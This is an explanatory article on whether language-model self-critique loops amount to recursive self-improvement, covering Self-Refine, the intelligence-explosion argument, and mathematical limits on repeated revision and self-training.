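# Does Self-Critique by Language Models at Inference Time Point Toward Recursive Self-Improvement?

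## What a self-critique loop changes, and what recursive self-improvement would require

In self-critique, a language model drafts an answer, critiques it and then revises it. Recursive self-improvement is a much older idea, in which a machine gets better at improving itself, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. Some researchers regard self-critique as an early step towards recursive self-improvement, while others see it as a way to get more careful work out of a model without changing the model.

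### How a model answers, and how it revises

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating until the answer is complete. Because the choice of token is partly random, the same question can get different answers.

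The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Most of that training is pretraining on an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers then use smaller sets of examples and rewards to shape how the model responds. Ordinary use of the finished model, known as inference, doesn't change the weights, so only the text it processes differs from one moment to the next.

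Self-critique works entirely through that text. In *Self-Refine* (2023), one of the papers that established the procedure, a single model plays every part, with three prompts and no training. The first prompt produces a draft:

y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

Here x is the user's request, p_gen is an instruction to answer it, the double bar joins the two texts end to end, and M is the model. The same model then receives the draft with a prompt for feedback. Next, it receives the draft and the feedback with a prompt for a better version, y₁. These two steps repeat until some stopping condition is met.

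In one of the paper's examples, a user mentions an interest in playing table tennis. The feedback on the model's first reply is that it is not engaging because it contains no information about table tennis, and the revised reply is livelier and responds to the user's interest. The revision doesn't change the model's weights, so if another user mentions table tennis in a new session, the model computes its first reply from the same probabilities as before.

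### Four things that can change

Revising a reply is the shortest-lived of several kinds of improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks over many steps. It divides an agent into the model and its harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model. It adds a third element, the improver, which is whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes.

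| What changes | Example | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | A reply rewritten after criticism | Until the session ends |
| The harness | A lesson saved to memory, a new tool, edited instructions | Until a later edit removes it |
| The weights | Further training on the model's own best answers | As long as that version of the model is in use |
| The improver | A better procedure for proposing or testing changes | Through every later round that uses it |

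In practice, a change to the weights can be almost as short-lived as a change to an answer. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, describe a growing body of work on test-time training, which adjusts the weights during use for one query or one session.

This classification does not depend on where the criticism comes from. Software tests are far more dependable than a model's opinion of its own code, but the revision still produces only one corrected program. Liu and colleagues point out that saving the program to disk does not change this, because the agent has improved only if the revision also changes something it will use on other tasks. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) include a similar requirement in their definition of self-improvement in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. The process must be autonomous, meaning that no person has to correct each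 round, and continuous, meaning that the results of one round feed the next. They allow outside judges and teacher models if the whole cycle runs automatically. A model can revise a single answer with full autonomy and still not meet the continuity requirement.

### When improvement becomes recursive

Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)( X(k) ; Φ(k) )

X is the thing being improved, k is the version number, Φ is the feedback, and I is the improver. In a self-critique loop, X is the draft, Φ is the criticism, and I is the model together with its prompts for criticising and revising. After ten rounds the loop has produced X(10), but I(10) is the same model and prompts as I(0), with more text to read.

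For the process to be recursive, the improver has to take its own turn as the thing under improvement:

I(k+1) = I(k)( I(k) ; Φ(k) )

Recursive self-improvement also requires the changed improver to be better than the old one, and it may be no better or even worse. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts Duan and colleagues' distinction between structural and effective recursion. Recursion is structural when an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement. It is effective when that revision also yields better successors, on a comparable budget and by an independent assessment. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses a looser criterion, requiring only that a change the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about, so a system could meet it while getting steadily worse at improving itself.

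An agent can improve while the process that improves it does not, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a fixed search program tries edits to a coding agent and keeps those that raise the agent's score. The agent may improve for twenty versions in a row even though the search program gets no better at finding edits.

Chen and colleagues make a different distinction, between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement. Bounded refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator and tends to settle. An open-ended process also rewrites the criteria or the machinery of improvement, with no fixed standard, so it need not settle. They collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study the bounded kind. That count is rough, because keyword rules and a single annotator sorted the papers, and it excludes work that companies keep private.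 The distinction also combines rewriting the machinery of improvement with lacking a fixed standard, although the first can happen without the second. An agent could rewrite its own improver, which would make it recursive in Liu and colleagues' sense, and still be judged by a fixed set of external tests.

### The argument for an explosion

The idea that machines might build better machines without limit predates any program that could attempt it. In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that an automaton can build something more complex than itself only if it exceeds a critical level of "complication", and that the process can then become "explosive". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, traces the argument from von Neumann to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long, and then to the statistician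 I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion in 1959.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints Good's best-known version of the argument, which dates from 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The argument starts from a machine that is already better than anyone at designing machines, so by itself it gives no reason to expect an explosion from a system that can improve its own drafts.

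*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts the main later attempts to say what a lesser machine would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI" was meant to improve its ability to improve, as well as its performance at tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Roman Yampolskiy distinguished weak recursive self-improvement, which works within a fixed method and has diminishing returns, from a strong form that increases the ability to improve.

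Whether such a process would explode depends on its returns. Yudkowsky borrows a number from nuclear physics, k, the average number of neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes. (This k is unrelated to the version counter above.) The first reactor, in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes. In the analogy, k is how much further improvement one unit of improvement produces. If k is above one, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

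If it is below one, the process is recursive but still dies out. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a machine whose returns grow only as the logarithm of the work it puts in. It invests w and gets back log(w); it reinvests that and gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. For w = 1,000,000, the first return is about 13.8 (using natural logarithms), and reinvesting it raises the return by only about 0.00001. The LessWrong glossary entry *recursive self improvement* therefore overstates the gains when it says that a system that can improve its ability to improve itself will make exponentially larger gains at each step. In an earlier post, of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky expected a process turned on itself to "either flatline, or FOOM", in the words of the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, and considered progress at a human pace very unlikely.

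### From revision to a self-improving model

The link between this argument and today's models is clearest in work on test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, called using more of it to improve outputs "a critical step towards building generally self-improving agents". They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems. The model used its extra computation either to revise its answers repeatedly or to run a search in which a trained verifier scored candidate solutions. Fitting the method to each problem's difficulty took about a quarter of the computation needed to get the same results by sampling many answers and keeping the one the verifier scored highest. On problems the model could sometimes solve without the extra computation, it outperformed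 a model about 14 times larger when total computation was held equal.

The paper ended by proposing to turn this into a loop by training the model on the better answers, then starting again. Its analysis favoured this plan because extra inference is most worthwhile when a model has to generate little text compared with the amount used in pretraining, and the paper expected self-improvement pipelines to fall in that range.

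In its strongest form, the claim is that revision produces better answers than the model's first attempts, and that training on those answers makes the next model's first attempts as good as the old model's revisions. The new model then revises from a higher starting point. Since the same weights produce both the drafts and the criticisms, training that improves the drafts may also improve the critic. The process resembles Good's intelligence explosion only if the critic does improve. If it stays fixed, the gains stop once the model has learned what that critic can recognise.

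Snell and colleagues tested only the first link. They proposed distillation as future work and did not study methods in which the model writes out a critique. They also had to train their models specifically to revise, because prompting ordinary models to do so didn't work. On the hardest fifth of the problems, extra inference helped very little, and pretraining a larger model was a better use of compute.

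### The argument that revision only draws out what is there

When a model improves most on problems it can already sometimes solve, the improvement looks more like careful work than learning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that post-training cannot draw out an ability that pretraining never gave. It reports that training on just 1,000 worked examples brought a model level with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and reasons that so few examples could hardly have taught the model to reason, so the ability must have come from pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) similarly concludes that when models were trained by rewarding correct answers, their reasoning stayed within the bounds of the models they started from.

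The 1,000 examples are good evidence that one ability was already present, but weak evidence for a ceiling on what any later training can add. Post-training alters the same weights that pretraining does, so a longer course of it with new information might add what a short one did not. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) makes the more careful claim that additional reasoning, search and checking let a system use more of the abilities it already has, while tools, retrieved documents and new observations can change what is available to it.

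Both sides agree that rewriting a reply in a self-critique loop does not, alone, add anything to the model's weights. They disagree about whether the loop reaches answers the model could not otherwise have found, and whether training on those answers would make the model better at finding more.

### Three tests

**Persistence** means that the gain survives the session. Researchers can test for it by giving new tasks to two copies of a system, one that keeps the change and one that does not. A self-critique loop with fixed weights and no memory cannot pass this test, because nothing carries over to the next session. If the system has a memory file or is trained on its revised answers, it might pass, and an experiment is needed to find out.

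**Reach.** A self-critique loop extends a model's reach only if it solves problems that the model could not have solved by trying again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 100 tries with probability 63%, and in 500 tries with probability 99%. A loop that raises the first-try success rate from 1% to 60% is valuable, but it doesn't extend the model's reach, because the model could already solve the problem by resampling. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) formally distinguishes an efficiency improvement, which makes solutions that were already possible more reliable, from a capability expansion, which adds at least one problem that the original model cannot solve under any amount of resampling.

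A model usually gives some tiny probability to any string of tokens, including the right answer, and no experiment can sample without limit. The test therefore needs a stated sampling budget and a reliable way to recognise the right answer among the samples. Passing it does not show that the weights have changed. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), the weights stay fixed while a search recombines the model's own attempts, and combining two failed attempts at a mathematics problem can produce a solution that a verifier confirms.

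**Compounding.** Gains compound if each one makes the next easier. To test for this, researchers should compare the new improver with a frozen copy of the old one. Comparing each round's gain with the previous round's is not enough. Easy improvements tend to come first, so gains can shrink even while the improver gets better, and a larger budget can make gains grow even if the improver hasn't changed. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of self-improving robots, sets the same standard for strict recursion: the changed process has to make the next improvement better than the unchanged process would have. Liu and colleagues add that both improvers should start from the same system with the same resources, and that researchers should separately report the resources used to build the new one. Inside an AI company, the improver also includes the human staff, which makes this comparison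 much harder to run. One success would show only that one improver was better than its predecessor. The intelligence explosion Good described would require that advantage to persist over many generations, even as finding and checking each new change takes more resources.

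## What the mathematics says about repeated self-correction

In a self-critique loop with fixed weights, each round usually adds less than the one before, so gains tend not to compound. A short calculation shows why, using only two rates that researchers can measure from a single round of revision.

### Two rates and a ceiling

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and then revises every answer, fixing some wrong answers and spoiling some right ones. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models this with two probabilities. The confidence level (CL) is the probability that a right answer stays right after revision, which is one minus the harm rate. The critique score (CS) is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right, which is the recovery rate.

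Let Accₜ be the share of answers that are right after t rounds. These are the right answers that survived the latest round plus the wrong ones that the model repaired:

Accₜ = CL × Accₜ₋₁ + CS × (1 − Accₜ₋₁)

Writing α for CL − CS turns this into Accₜ = α × Accₜ₋₁ + CS. There is one accuracy, U, that a further round leaves unchanged. Setting U = αU + CS and solving gives

U = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Subtracting U from both sides of the recurrence shows that every round multiplies the distance from U by α. After t rounds,

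Accₜ = U − αᵗ(U − Acc₀)

Each round's gain is therefore α times the previous round's gain. In practice α lies between 0 and 1, because a model is more likely to finish with a right answer if it started with one, so the gains shrink by a constant factor and accuracy levels off at U. The model may keep changing its answers at that point, but it introduces as many errors as it corrects.

The formula for U doesn't include the starting accuracy, so if the two rates stay the same, better first drafts don't change the final accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, sets of initial answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct. Accuracy converged to the same value each time.

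### Two examples

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 29 models, reports the counts needed for this calculation. Llama-3.1-8B answered 230 of 1,319 school-level math word problems from the GSM8K benchmark correctly. When it revised its answers, it changed 44 of the correct ones to wrong ones and corrected 381 of the 1,089 wrong ones. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B answered 2,921 of 3,270 yes/no reading questions from BoolQ correctly. When it revised, it changed 159 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 122 of the 349 wrong ones.

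| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| First answers (measured) | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| After one round (measured) | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| After two rounds (extrapolated) | 54.7% | 87.5% |
| After three rounds (extrapolated) | 60.1% | 87.1% |
| Limit, U (extrapolated) | about 64.7% | about 86.5% |

Only the first round is a measurement. The later figures assume that both rates stay where they were.

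Only the larger model lost accuracy, even though the two had the same recovery rate and it was far less likely to spoil a right answer. It had only 349 wrong answers to repair and more than eight times as many right ones to spoil. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) shows that self-correction raises accuracy only when the recovery rate exceeds the harm rate multiplied by Acc₀ / (1 − Acc₀), where Acc₀ is the starting accuracy. That multiplier is 3 at a starting accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. Llama-3.1-70B would have needed to repair about 46% of its errors to break even.

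A large gain from revision can therefore come from a poor first attempt as much as from a good critic. With the smaller model's rates, a model that started at 80% would fall to about 72% after one round.

### How well the assumptions hold

The recurrence for a single round is true by definition. Predicting later rounds requires the rates to stay constant, and there is some evidence that they do. Yang and colleagues estimated both rates from one round, predicted the next few, and found that the predicted curves were close to the measured ones over five rounds. They tested only some combinations of their eight models and eight datasets. Their prompt repeated the question and showed the model only its latest answer.

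A loop that keeps every draft and criticism in the prompt gives the model different input each round, and the rates can be sensitive to input. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the prompt also included material written by another model, it broke 100 of the same programs, with the same instructions and tests.

Even if the model sees only its latest answer, the formula treats all wrong answers to a question as equally easy to fix, but a slip in the last line of a calculation is probably easier to fix than a misreading of the question. Reitich tested how much this simplification matters with a chain of two revision steps. Mistral revised its answers using Llama's solutions, and then Qwen checked the results. If only being right or wrong carries over from one step to the next, multiplying the rates for the separate steps should give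 the rates for the whole chain. The two sets of rates differed by 2 to 6 percentage points on average, and by as much as 13 for some types of problem. That is a fairly good approximation, although a chain of different models is only indirect evidence about one model revising its own work.

Averaging over questions can also mislead, because the recovery rate can fall even when the model's ability on each question stays the same. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers, with a 70% chance of repairing each of 50 and no chance of repairing the rest. In the first round it repairs 35, a recovery rate of 35%. Of the 65 errors left, only 15 are repairable, so the second round repairs about 10 and the recovery rate drops to 16%. In the third round it is about 6%, because most of the repairable errors have already been fixed.

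*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) gives a reason to expect this pattern. It proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, in how they set up a problem rather than in arithmetic. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. If setup errors tend to survive the early rounds, the recovery rate will fall as the loop continues. The harm rate could also rise, because the model may easily undo a correction it barely got right.

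Reitich's results show that average rates predict accuracy much less well when the mix of questions changes. In an experiment on arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, average rates predicted accuracy on new problems to within about 0.8 percentage points when the mix stayed the same. When the test contained only one level at a time, the typical error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level cut it to 3.8. A self-critique loop changes its own mix because each round removes some kinds of error faster than others. The 64.7% limit for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore a rough projection, and quite possibly too high. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five passes on multiple-choice questions and found almost no additional information gained after the first revision.

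### What an oracle changes

Suppose an oracle, a verifier that is always right, tells the model which answers to leave alone. The model then never spoils a right answer, so CL = 1 and the formula becomes

Accₜ = 1 − (1 − CS)ᵗ(1 − Acc₀)

Accuracy here tends to 100%. With a recovery rate of 35%, ten rounds would leave about 1.3% of the original errors. Yang and colleagues simulated this case and found that accuracy did climb towards 100%.

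The result depends on every question having some chance of repair. In the example with 100 wrong answers, an oracle would prevent any harm, but 50 of the answers would stay wrong however long the loop ran. This problem doesn't show up on multiple-choice tests, because a model gives every option some probability. With four options, a model that never repeats a rejected answer must reach the right one after at most three rejections, even if it guesses at random, because the information comes from the oracle's answer key.

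A model may also be unable to fix an answer even when it is told the answer is wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* gave five models oracle feedback on whether each of their answers was right, but their accuracy was only 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with ordinary self-reflection.

### Many chains can beat one

U is a limit on the average accuracy of a single chain of revisions. A system that runs many chains and takes a vote can do better. Suppose each chain ends on the right answer 30% of the time and on any given wrong answer at most 10% of the time. The average accuracy is 30%, but with enough chains the right answer will almost always win the vote.

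Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used this effect in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*. They applied the same two-rate model to each question separately and tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On nine of the problems, the most common of 128 independent answers was wrong. They then ran 64 chains of repeated checking and revision, and a vote over the chains' final answers solved five of the nine. For one of those five, all 128 original answers had been wrong.

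This apparent extension of the model's abilities comes from an unequal comparison. Sixty-four chains of up to 80 rounds produce thousands of answers to each problem, compared with 128 in the original test. A model with a 1% or 2% success rate could also fail all 128 attempts. The experiment does show that a larger system built from the same weights can exceed the low ceiling of a single chain. The chains also settled at very different levels from one problem to another, as expected from the averaging problem.

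### How much a verifier can contribute

The two-rate model treats criticism and revision as one step. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates them by studying a simpler procedure, in which a model generates many answers and a verifier selects which to keep.

Let u(x, y) be the true score of answer y to question x. J(f) is the average true score when model f answers questions from some task. A verifier g gives each answer a score of its own, û(x, y), which may be mistaken. A function w converts that score into a weight, for example 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The reweighted model, f[w(û)], produces each answer with a probability proportional to

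f(y | x) × w(û(x, y))

The generation-verification gap is the resulting rise in the average score:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

In self-improvement, the generator f and the verifier g are the same model. Suppose it answers a question correctly 40% of the time and, as verifier, accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it keeps 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, and the gap is 24 points (64 minus 40). The gap would be zero if the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, or if it never produced a right answer, however good it was as a verifier.

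Song and colleagues then consider distilling the filtered answers into the model's weights. The new model improves by at least the gap minus whatever the training fails to copy. Lasting improvement therefore requires answers that vary in quality, a verifier that can tell better answers from worse ones, and training that reproduces the filtered answers accurately.

A simple argument shows why training repeatedly with a fixed verifier soon stops improving a model. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and training copies the accepted answers perfectly, the new model produces only answers that the verifier accepts. Filtering them again removes nothing, so the gap is zero after one round, even though 36% of the answers in the example are still wrong. If the verdicts are partly random, more rounds can help. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by its chance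 of acceptance, which gradually concentrates the model on the answer the verifier is most likely to accept, whether or not that answer is right.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this concentration "sharpening" in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. A sharpened model gives most of its probability to the answers that the original model rated most highly. The rating could come from asking the original model to judge its answers, but their mathematics mostly uses a simpler rating, the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer.

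A language model can fail to give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose it begins with A 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. It begins with B 40% of the time and continues the same way in 90% of those cases, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Always choosing the most likely next token leads to A, although the most likely complete answer begins with B. Finding the most likely complete answer can require an enormous search, even though calculating the probability of any one answer is easy.

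One way to sharpen a model is to sample many answers, keep the most probable and train on it. Another is to use reinforcement learning with the model as its own source of reward. Ideally, the second method raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to one, where β controls how close the new model must stay to the original. With β = 1, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 66%, 24% and 11%.

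Sharpening improves the model if the 50% answer is right. If the 30% answer is right, sharpening makes the model worse, and each further round makes the right answer less likely. Sharpening never changes the order of the answers, so repeating it can't move the right one to the top. The model's eventual accuracy is the share of questions on which the original model's most likely answer was right.

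The method also has to find those favourites. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient, the average over questions of

1 / (probability of the top-rated answer)

In the worst case, the number of samples needed provably grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. If the best answers typically have a probability of one in a thousand, the coefficient is about 1,000. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid this growth, but only under further assumptions about the model's structure.

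The theory assumes that highly rated answers tend to be good. The experiments give this some support, since choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. The assumption becomes riskier as the search grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a bad answer with a high rating. *Understanding Inference Time Compute*, an AISTATS talk on this line of research, reports that common methods don't improve steadily with more computation when the ratings come from a learned reward model.

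### Can a loop add information?

There is a more general argument against self-improvement. A model that criticises itself consults nothing except its weights and the text in front of it, so it can't end up with information that wasn't already there. A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes this precise. If Z is computed from Y alone, perhaps with some added randomness, then Z can't carry more information about X than Y does:

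I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

However many times a model revises its answer, the answer can't contain more information about the world than the model's weights and prompt did. The same is true of new weights trained only on the model's own answers.

The theorem is correct, but its definition of information leaves out the work needed to use that information. The number 8,051 contains complete information about its prime factors, because only one pair of primes multiplies to give it. Someone who works out that they are 83 and 97 has gained no information in the technical sense, but now knows something useful. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that self-improvement can extract "hidden knowledge" that a language model already has but can't easily access. Distilling the result into the weights then lets the model use it without repeating the search.

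How much the argument limits self-critique therefore depends on the subject. Self-critique can't reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has run, because that result doesn't follow from the model's weights. Mathematical theorems follow from axioms the model already has, so the inequality doesn't limit how much mathematics a model could discover through self-critique. A proof checker adds no information in this strict sense either, since its verdicts follow from fixed rules, but it can be very useful to a model that makes mistakes applying those rules.

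The inequality does not guarantee that the information will survive, either. A model retrained repeatedly on its own output can lose rare but correct material, a problem known as model collapse. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), filtering the output for quality slowed the collapse but did not stop it.

### When the solver catches up with the verifier

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model what happens when a system trains on its own selected answers over and over. They track two quantities. S is the model's average uncertainty about the answers it gives directly, and V is its uncertainty about the best answers it selects from a batch. Lower is better for both. The gap, G = S − V, drives the improvement:

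dS/dt = −aE

dV/dt = −bE

E ≈ k(G − G*)

Here a and b set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, k is a constant, and G* is the gap at which training stops helping. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the gap alone, with the solution

G(t) = G* + (G₀ − G*)e^(−k(a − b)t)

If a is greater than b, the solver catches up with the verifier and progress slows exponentially. S falls by a total of (G₀ − G*) × a/(a − b). If the verifier doesn't improve (b = 0), the solver only closes the usable gap it started with. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the solver gets twice as far, and if nine-tenths as fast, ten times as far.

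Sun and colleagues chose these equations because they describe the data well, and did not derive them from how neural networks work. In four tests of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, exponential curves fitted ten rounds of training with R² (the share of variation the curve accounts for) above 0.9. But the researchers assumed that a is greater than b, so the eventual flattening is built into the equations. Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of ability, because a model can become more certain of a wrong answer.

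Without that assumption, the same equations allow improvement to continue without slowing. If b equals a, the gap never closes and improvement continues at a steady rate. If b is greater than a, the gap widens and improvement accelerates. Improvement can't continue forever in this model, because uncertainty can't fall below zero, but the key condition is that the verifier improves at least as fast as the solver.

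### The line between fading and runaway gains

All these models can be compared with a simple series. Let the first gain be g, and let each gain be m times the one before. The total after n rounds is

g + mg + m²g + … + mⁿ⁻¹g

This m plays the part of k in Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, and the dividing line is again 1. Below it, the total approaches g/(1 − m) and goes no further. At exactly 1, the total rises by the same amount every round, and if m stays above 1 it grows without limit. With a first gain of 10 units, the totals are:

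| m | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | None |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | None |

An exception arises when the multiplier changes between rounds. If m is always below 1 but approaches 1, the total can still grow without limit. The gains 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do this, though their total is only about 14 after a million rounds. Conversely, the total stays finite if m is above 1 for a while but later settles at a value below 1.

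In a self-critique loop with fixed rates, m is α, or CL − CS. Since both rates lie between 0 and 1, α can't exceed 1, however long the loop runs. It equals 1 only if the model never spoils a right answer and never repairs a wrong one, in which case there is no gain to multiply.

Training a model on its own revised answers doesn't raise the limit unless it also changes the harm and recovery rates. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B reached its projected limit of 64.7% and its developers trained it to give those answers at the first attempt. The new model would start at 64.7%, and if the rates stayed the same, further revision would not improve its accuracy.

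The limit U depends only on the ratio of the harm rate to the recovery rate, so training has to lower that ratio to raise the limit. Halving the harm rate alone would raise it from 64.7% to about 79%, but halving both rates would leave it unchanged. This is a problem if stronger models make deeper errors, because training that removes the easy mistakes could lower the recovery rate on the rest.

In the solver-verifier model, each unit of the gap that the solver closes opens m = b/a units of new gap, because the verifier has improved in the meantime. Gains could run away only if, in every generation, better answers produced a verifier that was better by at least as much.

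The system would also need a supply of harder problems. Accuracy on a fixed test can't exceed 100%, so even the scores of a system undergoing an intelligence explosion would flatten. A runaway process could only show up on a scale with no upper limit, such as the difficulty of the problems a system can solve or the speed at which it makes further improvements.

Finally, the series does not include the amount of computation each round takes. Suppose each gain is 1.1 times the last, but each round takes 1.5 times as much computation as the one before. The total gain still has no upper limit, but it grows roughly as the 0.235th power of total computation, so a thousandfold increase in computation raises the total gain only about fivefold.

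## Experiments in which the model is its only critic

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own answers without any new information. To test it, researchers give a model a set of questions and score its answers before and after revision. The model's weights and the questions stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the second pass. The criticism may have caused the change, but it could also have come from the extra computation, a clearer instruction in the second prompt, or the luck of another try.

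### Large gains in style, almost none in mathematics

In *Self-Refine*, researchers ran the loop for up to four rounds on seven tasks, using GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Worked examples in the feedback prompt showed the model how to point to a particular fault and propose a concrete remedy. Each revision prompt included all the earlier drafts and feedback. GPT-4's scores rose on every task, but by very different amounts:

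| Task | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: reply to a user | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal: rewrite a text to express the opposite feeling | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Constrained generation: use 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Code readability | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Acronym generation | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Code optimisation: make a program faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics word problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

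These scores are on different scales. In mathematics, the score is the share of problems solved, and in constrained generation, it is the share of required concepts that appear in the text. For dialogue, judges chose between the draft and the revision, so the two scores add up to 100. The revision won about three in four comparisons. Some judgments came from people and others from GPT-4. Using GPT-4 as a judge is a weakness when it is also the model being tested.

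GPT-4 had little room to improve in mathematics, but GPT-3.5 started at 64.1% and still did not improve. The problem was the feedback. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the models gained more than 5 points.

When a model is asked to write a sentence using a list of concepts, it can find a missing concept by comparing its sentence with the list, and many sentences would satisfy the request. A math problem has only one correct final answer, and a solution with a wrong equation in the middle can read as smoothly as a correct one.

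The researchers also examined 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics by hand. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. In only 6% did the model fail to apply good feedback correctly. Only strong models applied feedback this reliably. Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, often repeated its draft or invented a conversation when asked to revise, even when given correct feedback.

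Later rounds added less. Averaged over the three models, scores on constrained generation rose 11.3 points in the first round, 6.4 in the second and 3.0 in the third. This is close to the two-rate model's prediction that gains shrink by a constant factor each round.

### Three objections to the early results

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known challenge to self-correction. In its experiments, models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In a separate condition, the loop ended as soon as the model's answer matched an answer key. The tests included CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

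| Model and benchmark | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

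GPT-4 answered a sample of 200 GSM8K questions and then reviewed and revised its answers. With no outside feedback, it ended with 13 fewer correct answers than it started with. It gained four correct answers when the answer key was used to decide when it should stop revising, though the key gave it no information about how to solve the questions.

Self-correction sometimes worked. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and buys 0.75 gift bags per guest because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-3.5 first removed the absent quarter from the guest list and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave a cost of $18. On review, it corrected the double subtraction and got the right answer, $24. Over the whole benchmark, however, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA tend to be loosely relevant to the question,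 and Huang and colleagues think asking for a review pushed the model towards one of them.

Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to review its answer and "find problems", which implies that there are some. They also tried three prompts with more neutral wording on GPT-4-Turbo. With the best of these, two rounds of revision lowered accuracy by half a percentage point on each benchmark, or one question in 200. The better-supported conclusion is therefore that these models gained nothing from reviewing their reasoning. How much they lost depended heavily on the model and the prompt.

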